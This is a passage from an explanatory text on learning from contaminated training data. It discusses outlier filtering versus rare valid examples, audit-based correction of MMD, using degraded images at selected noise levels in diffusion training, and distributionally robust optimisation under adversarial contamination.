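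But the right model is different in each case. The table gives the average loss on valid readings, in nats.

| Model | If the readings at 20 are errors | If they are a genuine minority |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 1.42 | 3.42 |
| Two-peaked mixture | 1.43 | 1.47 |

Wrongly keeping the readings increases the log loss by 0.01 nats, while wrongly dropping them increases it by 1.95 nats. When in doubt, keeping them is therefore much safer in terms of log loss, provided the model is flexible enough to fit them with a separate peak. But if the readings are errors, 1% of the generated readings would be wrong, and an anomaly detector might accept similar errors in future.

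In *TailedCore*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2025) found this conflict in photographs of industrial products. Their training sets mixed common products, some of them defective, with products that appeared in only a few images. An existing detector that discards the 15% of image patches that look most unusual removed defects, but also most patches of the rare products. PatchCore, which deliberately stores a varied set of patches, kept both the rare products and the defects.

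For each training image, their method uses features of the whole image to estimate how many images show the same product. A small defect changes these features very little, while a different product changes them a lot. The method then adds to the cleaned set a representative selection of patches from the products it judges to be rare. This worked better than existing detectors in most of their tests, but it assumes that the rare products' images contain no defects, which it can't check from the images alone.

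Classification has the same problem. *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (2026) describes methods that treat low-loss examples as correctly labelled, and a refinement that recovers some high-loss ones. When many labels are wrong, however, examples from rare classes become hard to distinguish from mislabelled ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that practitioners often filter out rare valid examples as outliers. They also create extra variations of corrupted examples, mistaking them for valuable rare cases.

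### Checking a random sample

One source of outside information is an audit, in which someone checks a random sample of the data by hand. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (Gligić and Farahi, 2026) combines a small audit with automatic scores for every point in the dataset. The scores run from 0 to 1 and estimate whether a point is valid, but they can be inaccurate.

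For example, suppose a pool contains 10,000 images, of which 4,000 are valid, and the automatic scores add up to 5,000. In a random audit of 1,000 images, the scores might add up to 500 while the auditor finds 400 valid images. The scores are too high by 100 in the audit, which scales up to 1,000 in the whole pool, so the corrected total is 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000.

The same correction works for the total of any quantity f over the valid points:

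Σ s_j f(x_j) + (N/m) Σ_audited (v_j − s_j) f(x_j)

The first sum runs over all N points, whose scores are s_j. The second runs over the m audited points, where v_j is 1 for a valid point and 0 for a bad one. The estimate's average over all possible random audits equals the true total however poor the scores are, although poor scores make individual estimates noisier. Gligić and Farahi apply the correction to the sums over pairs of points in MMD, which then estimates the distance to the valid data rather than to the whole pool.

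They tested this on 10,000 images, of which 40% were valid handwritten digits and 60% were contaminants, characters from other writing systems. They audited 1,000 images and trained three kinds of generator, including a normalising flow and a VAE. For all three, training with corrected MMD produced samples closer to clean digits, as measured by MMD, than training with ordinary MMD or the generator's usual objective.

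For the flow at 60% contamination, the corrected method's MMD² was 0.0012, about 21 times lower than without correction. At 80% contamination, it was 0.0037, compared with 0.046 without correction and 0.00055 for a flow trained with perfect knowledge of which images were valid.

Two details weaken these results. The researchers measured success mainly with the same kind of discrepancy that their method minimises, and some of the usual objectives were competitive when measured by FID. The corrected method also beat training on the audited valid images alone only up to 50% contamination. At 60%, the audit provides about 400 valid images, and the rest of the pool may add too little information to offset the extra noise.

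The audit is most valuable when bad data look ordinary. In another experiment, Gligić and Farahi trained networks to predict the strength of concrete that had cured for 28 days. They contaminated the training data with measurements of weaker concrete that had cured for a week or less, and hid the curing time. At 60% contamination, the test error was 0.76 with squared error, 0.77 with a Huber loss, 0.98 with ordinary MMD and 0.58 with the corrected version. Limiting the influence of large errors doesn't help much when the contaminants' errors are only moderate.

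An audit has to sample records at random and judge them accurately. If an auditor mistakes the readings of patients in crisis for typing errors, the correction will repeat that mistake throughout the dataset.

### Using bad images only where they help

Deleting a bad example can waste useful information. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (Daras, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) makes use of such examples by relying on the fact that diffusion models learn to remove noise at many levels. A blurred photograph is a poor guide to fine detail, but high noise hides fine detail anyway, and the photograph still shows what a scene looks like overall.

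Their theory shows that adding noise makes any two distributions more alike. In the running example, the total variation distance between the two clusters is practically 1 without noise, 0.38 after adding noise with a standard deviation of 20, and 0.08 with a standard deviation of 100. Once the distance is small, the benefit of more data can outweigh the error from using the wrong distribution.

One method decides at which noise levels an image is safe to use by training a classifier on images already known to be good or bad, with varying amounts of noise added. The classifier outputs the probability that an image is good. For a blurred image, this probability is close to 0 at low noise and rises towards 0.5 as the noise makes the blur undetectable. The generative model is then trained on the image only at noise levels above the point where the probability passes a threshold, such as 0.45.

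In a test on CIFAR-10, 90% of the images were blurred. At the strongest blur, training on all the images gave an FID of 45.32 (lower is better), and training on only the clean 10% gave 8.79. Training on the clean images plus the blurred ones, with the blurred ones used only at high noise levels, gave 6.16.

Photographs of the wrong subject can still help train a diffusion model at low noise levels, where it mostly sharpens small patches and a patch of cat fur can look much like a patch of dog fur. Daras and colleagues trained a model on 10% of a set of dog photographs and added cat photographs only at low noise levels. The FID for dogs improved from 12.08 to 8.92.

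They also trained a text-to-image model on four large datasets, one of which contained 10.7 million images from an outdated generator. Using those images only at high noise lowered the FID from 12.37 to 10.61. Fine-tuning on the best images instead gave a slightly better FID of 10.27 but less varied results. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the gain was small. The test FID of the largest model fell from 2.88 to 2.78 without guidance, a technique that steers samples towards the requested category.

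The method works better for blur than for missing areas or changes in colour or contrast, which remain visible until the noise is very strong. It also depends on how the developer defines good and bad images. For ImageNet, Daras and colleagues used an automatic quality score and counted the top 10% of images as good, so they would have treated a rare but valid style as low quality if it scored low.

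### Preparing for a different test population

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) also has "robust" in its name, but it addresses a different problem. It prepares a model for use on a population that differs from the training population, by minimising the worst loss over all distributions Q near the data distribution p:

min over θ, max over Q near p, of E_Q[loss(x; θ)]

Optimistic reweighting uses the nearby distribution that the model fits best, while distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) uses the one with the highest loss. If the 1% of readings around 20 come from patients in crisis, and another hospital treats many more such patients, DRO is sensible because it gives those readings more weight. If the readings are typing errors, DRO makes the damage worse. For example, one version of DRO minimises the average loss over the worst 5% of training points. As long as the outliers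 have the highest losses, their weight in the training objective rises from 1% to 20%.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) separates data errors from population shifts. Errors enter between the clean population and the training set, before training, while a population shift happens afterwards. The method first limits the effect of the errors and then protects against shifts around the clean distribution.

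Wasserstein distance measures a shift in the data by the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A bound on this distance limits the average loss only if the loss grows no faster than linearly. With squared error, moving a fraction ρ/D of the data by a distance D shifts the distribution by only ρ in Wasserstein distance but adds about ρD to the average loss, which has no limit as D grows. The same is true of the Gaussian log loss.

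Li and colleagues prove that, for suitable losses, an adversary who replaces a fraction ε of the training data can cause an error of at most order √ε in the DRO objective if the clean data have bounded variance in every direction. The guarantee covers models that predict from a weighted sum of the inputs, such as logistic regression, but not deep generative models.
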